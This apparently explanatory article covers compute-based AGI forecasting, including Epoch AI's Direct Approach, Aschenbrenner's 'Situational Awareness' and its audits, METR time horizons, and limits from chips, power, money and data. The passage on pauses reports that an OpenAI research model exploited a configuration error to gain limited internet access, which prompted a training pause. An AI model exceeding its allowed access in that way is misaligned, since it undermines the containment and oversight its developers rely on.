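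Epoch AI based the length on scientific papers, reasoning that AI able to write papers indistinguishable from real ones would probably transform the economy. The middle of its range is about 21,000 tokens, and its median slowdown is 53. Together, these values allow an excess loss of about 0.0044 per token. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla model had an excess loss of roughly 0.2. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, reducing that to 0.0044 would take around 10³⁵ FLOP.

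That figure is very sensitive to its inputs. Under the same scaling law, a text ten times longer requires about three million times more compute. Epoch's 80% interval for the length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone spreads the target over thirteen orders of magnitude, the same as the range between Cotra's lowest and highest brain anchors. Epoch took both the length and the slowdown from an internal poll. Researchers could at least measure the slowdown, and Barnett and Besiroglu suggest doing so by testing how much text people need to tell a model from a human writer.

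The Direct Approach gives an upper bound on the compute needed because a model doesn't have to imitate people to do their work. If a grandmaster needed 250 moves on average to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, most games would end before the grandmaster could tell, so the program should play about as well as a grandmaster. But a program can also play superbly in a style unlike a person's, as in Go, and there may similarly be ways to automate research that take less compute than copying how scientists write. The bound is soft because it assumes that a law fitted to internet text also holds for scientific work and for runs ten orders of magnitude larger.

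To turn the bound into a forecast, Epoch AI took each target's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run in 2023, and multiplied it by five-sevenths on a logarithmic scale. This lowers a target of 10³⁵ FLOP to about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Combined with projections of spending, chips and algorithms, the adjusted targets gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, which Epoch defined as AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution. The 10th percentile was 2025 and the 90th was 2084. Epoch offered these dates as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its researchers' overall view.

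### Aschenbrenner's calculation

A much better-known forecast uses a looser scale of ability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued for it by counting orders of magnitude of progress.

He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. GPT-2 used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2019, and GPT-4 used between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Better algorithms added about another half an order of magnitude a year, a rate he took from Epoch AI's studies of image classifiers and language models.

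Aschenbrenner called the remaining source of progress "unhobbling", meaning removing practical handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. He thought letting a model work through maths problems step by step could help more than a tenfold increase in effective compute. Access to tools, longer inputs and software that breaks a job into stages also helped. In METR's tests of AI agents, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of tasks. Post-training raised this to 20% by release, and further post-training, tools and supporting software later raised it to nearly 40%.

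| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 orders of magnitude | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent that works like a remote colleague |

Aschenbrenner gave the second period as four years, but at one order of magnitude a year, that makes four orders of magnitude, not five. The difference is probably because GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost five years before the end of 2027. GPT-2 and GPT-4 were only about four years apart. So on his best guess, the second jump takes longer than the first, and its size is near the lower end of the range for the first.

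He did not convert unhobbling into orders of magnitude and add it to the total, but he roughly estimated the effect of one part of it, letting models think for longer. He compared the few hundred tokens of reasoning that a model could usefully write in 2024 to a few minutes of human thought, and several million tokens to months of work. In the board game Hex, a program could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using about sixteen times more compute during play. If language models behaved similarly, ten thousand times more thinking would help about as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

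Aschenbrenner never stated a compute target, but the calculation implies one. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an increase of five orders of magnitude gives about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP with the algorithms of GPT-4's time. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, the same target would be 2 to 6 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, slightly more than the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

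### From schoolchild to AGI

The case for stopping at five orders of magnitude rests on a comparison between AI models and children. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a primary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would probably take AI past people with PhDs and the best experts in a field. He acknowledged that comparing AI with human intelligence was "difficult and flawed" but thought it informative.

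The comparison is a poor scale for measuring ability, though it does describe how models impressed people at the time. GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph about the American Civil War, which no preschooler can do, yet it struggled to count to five. GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on exams but could not work on a project for a week, which many of them can do. A model's place on the scale depends on which abilities the forecaster looks at, and Aschenbrenner mostly looked at exams and short written answers.

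Steps in age are also unequal. Aschenbrenner joked that AI was developing at three times the speed of a child. At that rate, a 17-year-old would be about 29 after four more years. Adults of 29 are better than teenagers at most jobs largely because they have spent years learning them, and long-term memory was among the abilities that he said models still lacked. More training compute would not necessarily supply it. The argument therefore also depends on unhobbling succeeding, and he conceded that it might not, which would leave "expert chatbots" instead of expert colleagues.

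The strongest evidence in his favour is that performance has improved predictably with compute. He pointed to scaling trends over more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and to OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's success on programming problems had followed a smooth trend over six orders of magnitude. Those trends support the prediction that a model with 100,000 times more effective compute will be much better, but they don't establish that it will be good enough to replace a researcher, because nobody had measured researchers' ability on the same scale.

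If AGI took two such jumps instead of one, the same growth rate would put it in about 2032. But Aschenbrenner expected spending and chip improvements to slow after the early 2030s, and concluded that if AGI did not come within five to ten years, it might be a long way off. He also saw a real chance of an earlier stall, because developers were running out of internet text to train on. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, perhaps half the text in a large web archive once duplicates were removed, and research suggested that repeating the same text soon stops helping.

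His definition of AGI changes during the chapter. He describes it in one place as a system that can do nearly all cognitive jobs that people could do remotely, which is close to the usual meaning, and in another as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He treats the narrower ability as sufficient, arguing that millions of automated researchers could then solve whatever problems remained. A forecaster who uses his date for AGI in the broad sense also accepts this argument.

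### What the audits found

Aschenbrenner gave enough numbers for others to check his forecasts, and several readers have done so. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an audit on a personal blog, concludes that most of his forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026, but most of his political forecasts were not. He expected the US government to take over the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028 and to tighten export controls, but the laboratories remained private and the controls loosened.

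*Situational Awareness*, in section *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, forecast that the largest training cluster would have about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and a million in 2026, when it would use about 1 GW and cost tens of billions of dollars. Progress looked slow in June 2025, when the largest known training clusters had about 100,000 to 150,000 H100s and the forecast trend implied about 300,000. But by the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 had almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents, with 1.2 GW of IT power and a cost of about $47 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate. This is a good result for a forecast made two and a half years earlier, although no one has reported a training run that uses the whole site.

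He also forecast about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. Tom's Hardware counted $725 billion of planned capital spending that year by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone. Some of that money is not for AI, but AI spending is probably still higher than he forecast.

Effective compute is harder to check. If the largest run in late 2026 uses between 5 × 10²⁶ and 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute has grown by 3.1 to 4.1 orders of magnitude since GPT-4's release. His trend implies 3.7, which is within that range, but a considerably slower trend would fit too.

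Checks on his other inputs have the same weakness. Estimates made in 2025 put algorithmic gains at 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year and unhobbling at 0.2 to 0.9, and both ranges include 0.5. However, the estimates come largely from multiplying the gains developers claimed for separate techniques, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the combined gain can be much smaller than that product. Two of the audits published in 2026 also relied on Claude, an AI model, for much of the research.

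Aschenbrenner's specific predictions about AI ability did well. When he wrote, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, and experts scored about 80% in their own fields. He expected models to beat the test within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an audit of his predictions, records that GPT-5 scored 88.4% without tools and that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 94.3%. He also described models that reason at length, a few months before OpenAI released o1, its first such model. The audit credits him with real foresight here but adds that anyone who followed the chip industry closely could have made many of his infrastructure forecasts.

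Reviewers disagree about his prediction that open-source developers would find it much harder to compete. Some call it his clearest miss, because by mid-2026 they judged the best Chinese open models to be only three to six months behind the leading closed ones. Others think the gap at the frontier is larger and still matters. The dispute mainly affects forecasts of who will reach a given level of ability, and has little effect on compute forecasts of when the first developer will.

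The main prediction remains open until the end of 2027. Accurate forecasts of clusters and spending support his growth rates, but they provide no evidence about how much compute AGI needs. If effective compute grows as he predicted and AGI has not arrived by the start of 2028, his compute target will have been too low.

### The $100 billion revenue milestone

Some of the 2026 audits list revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest numerical miss, comparing his prediction of $100 billion in annualised AI revenue by mid-2026 with a highest figure of about $60 billion that spring. His wording in Situational Awareness was more cautious. He discussed when a big technology company, "Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.", would reach that rate from AI products, and described his answer of mid-2026 as a very naive extrapolation. Elsewhere in the chapter he called that rate plausible for such a company by about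 2026.

The extrapolation contains a small arithmetic error. He assumed annualised revenue of $10 billion in early 2025 and a doubling every six months. Growing tenfold to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so he should have arrived at autumn 2026. The same growth rate, starting from the $2 billion that OpenAI was reportedly earning in February 2024, reaches $100 billion in December 2026.

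The starting assumption was sound, since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the company's AI revenue at $13 billion a year in January 2025. Anthropic has grown fastest since then. Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026 and more than $65 billion by the end of July. In mid-2026 it was therefore a little over half of the milestone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), citing a stock-market filing, reports that it had reached about $81 billion by 31 October.

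If Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did between July and October, it would pass $100 billion in late January 2027. People familiar with the company's finances expected this before the end of 2026. Either date would be roughly half a year later than he suggested and within a few months of what his own assumptions imply. But Anthropic is not one of the established technology companies he had in mind, and its revenue does not show whether Google, Microsoft or Meta has reached the milestone. Revenue is also weak evidence about the compute target, because customers can pay a great deal for AI that falls well short of AGI.

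### METR's time horizon

The length of tasks that AI can complete is a more useful scale than exams or revenue. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this length using mostly software tasks. It times skilled people on the tasks and has AI models attempt them. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

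A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may finish them much faster. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |
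| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling and would move a forecast by only about a month.

The growth rate depends on where the trend starts. In METR's January 2026 data, the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months, although the Institute's is for the 80% horizon. If progress has sped up, the recent trend is the better guide, but it covers fewer models, so one unusual result can distort it more easily.

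METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs enough tasks that the model fails. Few of its tasks take people longer than a day or two, so a strong model succeeds at most of them, and the curve fitted to its success rate crosses 50% near or beyond the length of the longest tasks. A few more successes or failures, or a slightly different curve, can change the estimate greatly. This is why METR gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and why a forecaster should not use that value to decide whether growth has slowed or sped up.

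Even with a perfect measurement, we would not know how long a horizon AGI requires. The next table extends the trend from 16 hours in March 2026 to horizons of one working month (about 170 hours) and one working year (about 2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 196 days | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |

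There is no strong reason to prefer either length. Most people divide a year's work into tasks that take days or weeks, which suggests a month might be enough. But METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, while real work often involves vague instructions, other people and knowledge that nobody has written down. A model might therefore need a horizon of many years on METR's tasks before it could reliably do an ordinary year's work. The tasks also provide little evidence about law, teaching or management, so the trend is a better guide to automated programming than to AGI.

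### From time horizon to compute target

Extrapolating the horizon by calendar date assumes that the inputs that drive it will keep growing at the same pace. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model avoids this assumption by making the horizon depend on effective compute, so the horizon grows more slowly if developers add compute more slowly. The model can also convert the horizon needed for an automated coder into a compute target.

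As a simplified example, suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles every four months, so that each order of magnitude of effective compute brings three doublings. Going from 16 hours to one working year takes seven doublings, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. If the largest run today is 10²⁷ FLOP, the compute target is about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's algorithms. Requiring a horizon of 100 working years would add nearly seven more doublings and raise the target to about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP.

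The doublings may not all need the same proportional increase in compute. Someone who can plan a month of work may need only a little more skill to plan a year, in which case later doublings would be easier. If each doubling needed 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the one before, the seven doublings would need 1.7 orders of magnitude instead of 2.3. Any number of further doublings would keep the total below 3.3, so the horizon would become unlimited at a finite amount of compute. If each doubling instead needed 10% more than the one before, the seven would need 3.2. These cases are still hard to tell apart using METR's data, because they differ only slightly until the horizon passes 16 hours.

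The modellers therefore have measurements of past horizons and estimates of past compute, but they have to guess what horizon an automated coder needs and how the difficulty changes from one doubling to the next. They also have to judge how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the programming. Monte Carlo simulation shows how much these guesses affect the forecast date, but not whether the ranges chosen for them are reasonable.

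The model's largest revision came mostly from a change in the last of these guesses, not from slower progress in the models that METR had tested. The December 2025 version put the automated coder three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario. The earlier model had assumed that partly automated research would already make algorithms improve much faster, bringing full automation of programming closer. The new one assumed smaller gains at that stage. Suppose the target is four orders of magnitude away and developers normally cover one a year. If AI assistance doubled their pace from the start, they would need two years, but if it sped them up by only a quarter on average, they would need more than three.

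In 2026 the evidence moved the forecasts in the opposite direction. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. After making their own adjustments to the model's results, its two forecasters moved their median dates for an automated coder earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both had the same model and METR data, so the two-year difference between their dates comes from judgement.

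The AI Futures Model has no comparable trend to extend from the automated coder to AGI. For the later milestones, it simulates how much faster research would go once AI did the programming, and how quickly AI would then improve at the other parts of research.

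## Projecting growth and calculating a date

After estimating present compute and the compute target, forecasters must project how fast effective compute will grow from one to the other. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth of four- to fivefold a year can continue until 2030, when the largest run would use about 10²⁹ FLOP. If the largest run in late 2026 uses between 5 × 10²⁶ and 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, fourfold growth a year would bring the largest run to 10²⁹ FLOP between spring 2029 and autumn 2030.

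The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute, with the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute can outpace supply as long as the leading developers take a growing share of the world's chips, and that share can still increase. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the chip industry. A forecast that extends today's growth beyond about 2030 therefore assumes that chip production will grow faster.

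### Power

*AI in 2030* projects that the largest training run will need about 10 GW by 2030, which only the largest power plants can generate. Developers can split a run between sites, add solar panels and batteries, or build their own gas plants. Epoch AI thinks runs above a few gigawatts may still prove too hard to organise by 2030. So far the largest sites are keeping up with the projection. If the capacity of the largest single site keeps doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's 1.2 GW, it will reach 10 GW in mid-2029.

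Requests for electricity are a poor guide to future supply. In August 2026, developers were asking to connect more than 1,800 projects to the Texas grid, about 90% of them data centres. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, they would draw more than 474 GW in total, about five times the grid's record demand. When the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the requests in September, it put only 66.4 GW in its top tier, and that was conditional.

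### Chips and memory

Larger increases in compute take longer to arrange. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how the delay between planning a project and using its compute varies with spending.

| A developer's investment in compute | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
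| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

The article argues that investors will commit a trillion dollars only in stages, waiting to see whether each stage earns money before deciding on the next. Longer lead times therefore slow every later stage. If compute spending kept growing 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's was when the article appeared, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. The article's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

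The reasoning is sound, but investors have been less patient than it assumes. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The article also gave late 2029 or 2030 as the opening date for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, but Epoch AI now projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028. Neither case is evidence about new chip factories, which have the longest lead times.

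Chip sales give no clear sign of a further slowdown. Growth in new computing capacity fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of another fall, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips. Memory speed has kept pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that, as of March 2026, the combined speed at which the world's AI chips can read their memory, which limits how fast they generate text, had been growing 4.1-fold a year.

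### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of this hardware. Their combined capital spending was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

The companies are nevertheless close to spending all the cash they generate. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report on their accounts, puts their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion and their cash from operations at $498 billion. A year earlier the figures were $257.4 billion and $401.7 billion. The companies have to fund further growth in spending from higher earnings, reserves or borrowing.

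LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion on capital investment in 2027. If that estimate covers the same four companies, their spending would grow about 1.6-fold. AI chips' performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold each year, so the money would buy roughly 2.4 times as much new compute. Even this very high level of spending would only keep supply growing at about its present rate.

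Fourfold growth in total supply would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, nearly 7% of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Investors are already nervous. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, says the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their latest results. But not every company is holding back. According to the same report, SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

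### Data and the length of training

People have written an estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens of public text. The datasets used to train language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, and *AI in 2030* projects that at this rate developers will use all of that text before 2030. Images, video and audio might add ten times as much data. Models can also generate training data. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of training data.

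A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, is more pessimistic, arguing that after 2027–2029 training compute will grow three to four times more slowly and developers will have no new natural text to use. On that view, repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. Much depends on whether generated data works outside fields such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. AGI must also do work that is hard to check, so a data shortage could delay it even if training runs keep growing.

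Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs, which cannot keep getting longer for much more time. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach nine months around 2027. Beyond nine months, a developer would do better to wait and start later with better chips and algorithms. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Runs may already have stopped getting longer, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at about two months.

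### Pauses and permits

Developers can also choose not to use compute they have. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after the company tightened security. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which quotes OpenAI's statement that the pause covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

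Pauses this short barely change a forecast. Losing 11 days of a 100-day run removes 11% of its training compute, and the developer can make that up by training for longer. Repeated pauses would matter more. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, covering five orders of magnitude takes about 4.9 years. If safety pauses stopped research for three months of every year, chips would keep arriving but algorithmic progress would slow by a quarter, and covering the same distance would take about 5.5 years.

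Governments can keep finished hardware idle in a similar way. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections. The same day, ERCOT paused approvals for data centres of 75 MW or more to start drawing power. In September Abbott halted environmental permits for data centres. The state's environmental regulator had resumed issuing them by 16 November, but as of 28 November National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had ended its pause. ERCOT's audit findings are due on 10 December. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until legislators agree stricter rules, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

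A satellite image can show that a building is finished, but not whether it has permission to use electricity. The last two buildings at Stargate Abilene, in Texas, may therefore be complete but unused if they still needed ERCOT's approval in August. An AGI forecast should probably subtract less compute than the blocked capacity, because developers can send their chips to other states.

A forecast that treats available compute as used compute leaves all of this out. The forecast can allow for short pauses by reducing the number of training days. A long pause, such as a national moratorium, needs its own scenario with a stated probability. As a rule of thumb, a year without growth delays the date by a year, and a year at half the usual rate delays it by six months.

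### How slower compute growth slows algorithms

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a shortage would probably slow algorithmic progress as well. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modelled this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025). Their model predicts METR's time horizon in four steps.

1. The horizon depends on effective compute alone. If C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, then horizon = F(A × C) for some function F.
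2. Algorithms improve through experiments. If E is the compute used for experiments, then dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
3. Because ideas get harder to find, a fixed amount of experimental compute produces ever smaller percentage gains. Steady progress needs steadily growing experiments. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, and because compute is growing so fast, it gets most of the way there within months.
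4. Developers divide their R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so both parts grow at the same rate.

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Given the four steps, this can happen only if each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same amount. The model then reduces to one line:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

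Growth here is in orders of magnitude or doublings a year. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked the model against two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use the same training methods. Across four orders of magnitude of training compute, the horizon rose almost as the model requires, with a tenfold increase in compute multiplying the horizon by about 2.8. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. Most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

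The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. It puts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, whereas the simple trend gives 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling-off in the two families is real, the delays grow, and even for a one-week horizon at 50% success the delay rises from two years to seven.

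Those dates are already outdated because they start from a doubling time of seven months. At the more recent pace of about four months, AI would reach a one-month horizon before the projected slowdown begins. The acceleration is also a problem for the model, because the two are consistent only if growth in R&D compute sped up too. The model's proportional rule is still useful for much more distant milestones, including AGI.

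The model's most contestable assumption is that only compute, never labour, limits research. If the model included human researchers, halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could matter far more, because their number might grow fast enough to keep algorithms improving on a nearly fixed stock of chips, a possibility the model excludes by assumption.

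### A full calculation

The example again assumes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026 and a target of 10³² FLOP with today's algorithms. The gap of five orders of magnitude is illustrative, not an estimate.

**Fast growth.** Epoch AI's figures imply 10.7-fold growth a year, which is log₁₀(10.7) = 1.03 orders of magnitude. At that rate, growing by 5 orders of magnitude takes 5 ÷ 1.03 = 4.9 years, which gives autumn 2031.

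**Slow growth.** Growth of 3.6-fold a year, the rate implied by Cotra and Davidson's inputs, is 0.556 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, 5 orders of magnitude take 5 ÷ 0.556 = 9.0 years, which gives a date of late 2035.

At the faster rate, developers cover 2.06 orders of magnitude in two years, leaving 2.94. If compute growth then halves, algorithmic progress also halves under the rule from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and developers cover 0.515 orders of magnitude a year. The rest takes 5.7 years, so the total is 7.7 years, which gives a date of summer 2034.

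In the third case, a forecaster who slowed compute growth but kept algorithms improving threefold a year would get 5.9 years, so the link between compute and algorithms adds almost two years. Each extra year of fast growth before the slowdown makes the forecast date a year earlier.

The table repeats the calculation for other gaps.

| Orders of magnitude to cover | Years at 10.7× | Years at 10.7× for two years, then half the rate | Years at 3.6× |
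|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 14.4 |

An error of one order of magnitude in the target shifts the projected date by about one year if growth stays fast, and by nearly two years if growth is slow or slows down early. An accurate target therefore matters more to forecasters who expect a slowdown.

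### Reporting a range

A single median date leaves out most of this. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 25% chance that the gap is three orders of magnitude, 35% that it is five, 20% that it is eight, and 20% that no amount of compute would be enough with current methods. The same forecaster gives a 30% chance to fast growth throughout, 50% to a slowdown after two years, and 20% to slow growth from the start.

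A forecaster who multiplies the weights and puts the table's dates in order gets a median of 7.7 years. Another who was certain of a five-order gap and a slowdown after two years would report the same median. But the first forecaster sees a 20% chance of AGI within four years, and a 34% chance that it takes more than 13 years or does not arrive by this route at all. A government deciding how urgently to prepare would want to know both probabilities. *From AGI to ASI* similarly argues that uncertainty about exponential growth widens so quickly that a mean or median may be of little use for decisions.

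The forecaster could instead report:

- about a 30% chance within 5 years
- 66% within 10 years
- 80% within 15 years
- 20% not by this method.

The report should also state the definition of AGI, the base year for algorithms and the growth paths behind the numbers. Multiplying the weights is only an approximation, because growth and the size of the gap are only roughly independent. Investors would probably spend more if AGI looked close.

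"Not by this method" covers a world in which AGI needs an idea that more compute will not supply. A more cautious forecaster would also include the chance that growth stops before developers reach the target. AGI might still arrive by another route, but this calculation cannot estimate when. Forecasters sometimes drop this case and rescale the remaining probabilities to 100%. In the example, that would raise the chance of AGI within ten years from 66% to about 83% without any new evidence.

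## Checking the date against economic models

The calculations so far include only the effect of money and chips on AI. Economists also model the reverse effect, in which AI that does useful work earns money for more chips and helps with research, so progress can lead to further progress. Their models are a limited outside check on a forecast date. AGI should affect economic growth, but the models address different questions, and only some of them produce a date.

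David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) extrapolates world output without reference to AI. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) takes AI's ability as given and estimates how much it will raise productivity. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's *GATE* combine compute with growth theory, and they are the only two of the four that produce dates for AGI.

| Model | Question | Answer |
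|---|---|---|
| Roodman | When would world output become infinite if its long-run pattern of growth continued? | 2047 (median) |
| Acemoglu | How much will AI raise productivity over ten years? | 0.66% in total |
| Full Takeoff Model | When could AI do all cognitive tasks, if spending and AI itself speed up research? | 2040 |
| *GATE* | When could AI do all tasks, if society invested in it as well as possible? | 2034 |

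### World output without AI

Roodman fitted a growth curve with random shocks to rough estimates of world output over the last 12,000 years. The curve's percentage growth rate rises with output, on the theory that a larger economy supports more people, who find more ideas. Output that grows this way becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, if one doubling takes 20 years and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years. Roodman knew that output can't become infinite, and he took the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable.

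Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses Roodman's data to calculate that the doubling time of output fell from 539 years around 1500 to 15 years around 1977, then rose to 23 years in 2000 and was 19 years in 2019. So the acceleration stopped about half a century ago. A common explanation is that richer families have fewer children, so extra output no longer brings extra researchers. AI could restore that link if money could buy machines that do research.

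This is a reason to expect faster growth after AGI, but it doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. The survey of AI researchers described earlier also gave a date of 2047, for high-level machine intelligence, but the match is a coincidence.

### Productivity with today's AI

Acemoglu's estimate is a product of four numbers:

- 19.9% of the economy's tasks, weighted by value, are ones that AI could affect.
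- Firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years.
- Doing so saves 27% of the labour cost of a task.
- Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of these tasks.

Multiplying them gives 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% more output from the same labour and capital after ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then cut the estimate to below 0.53%, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and check.

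These inputs describe AI as it was around 2023. The 27% is the average result of two experiments, one with people writing documents and one with customer-support staff, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. A forecaster who expected AGI within the ten years would change nearly all of them. If AI affected 80% of tasks, firms could profitably automate 80% of those, and doing so cut the labour cost of those tasks by 70%, the same formula would give 24%, about 36 times as much. Even that would probably be too low, since the formula is an approximation for small changes and leaves out new products and faster science. Acemoglu's 0.66% therefore depends on the assumption that AGI won't arrive and take over much of the economy within ten years, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

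### How the dated models work

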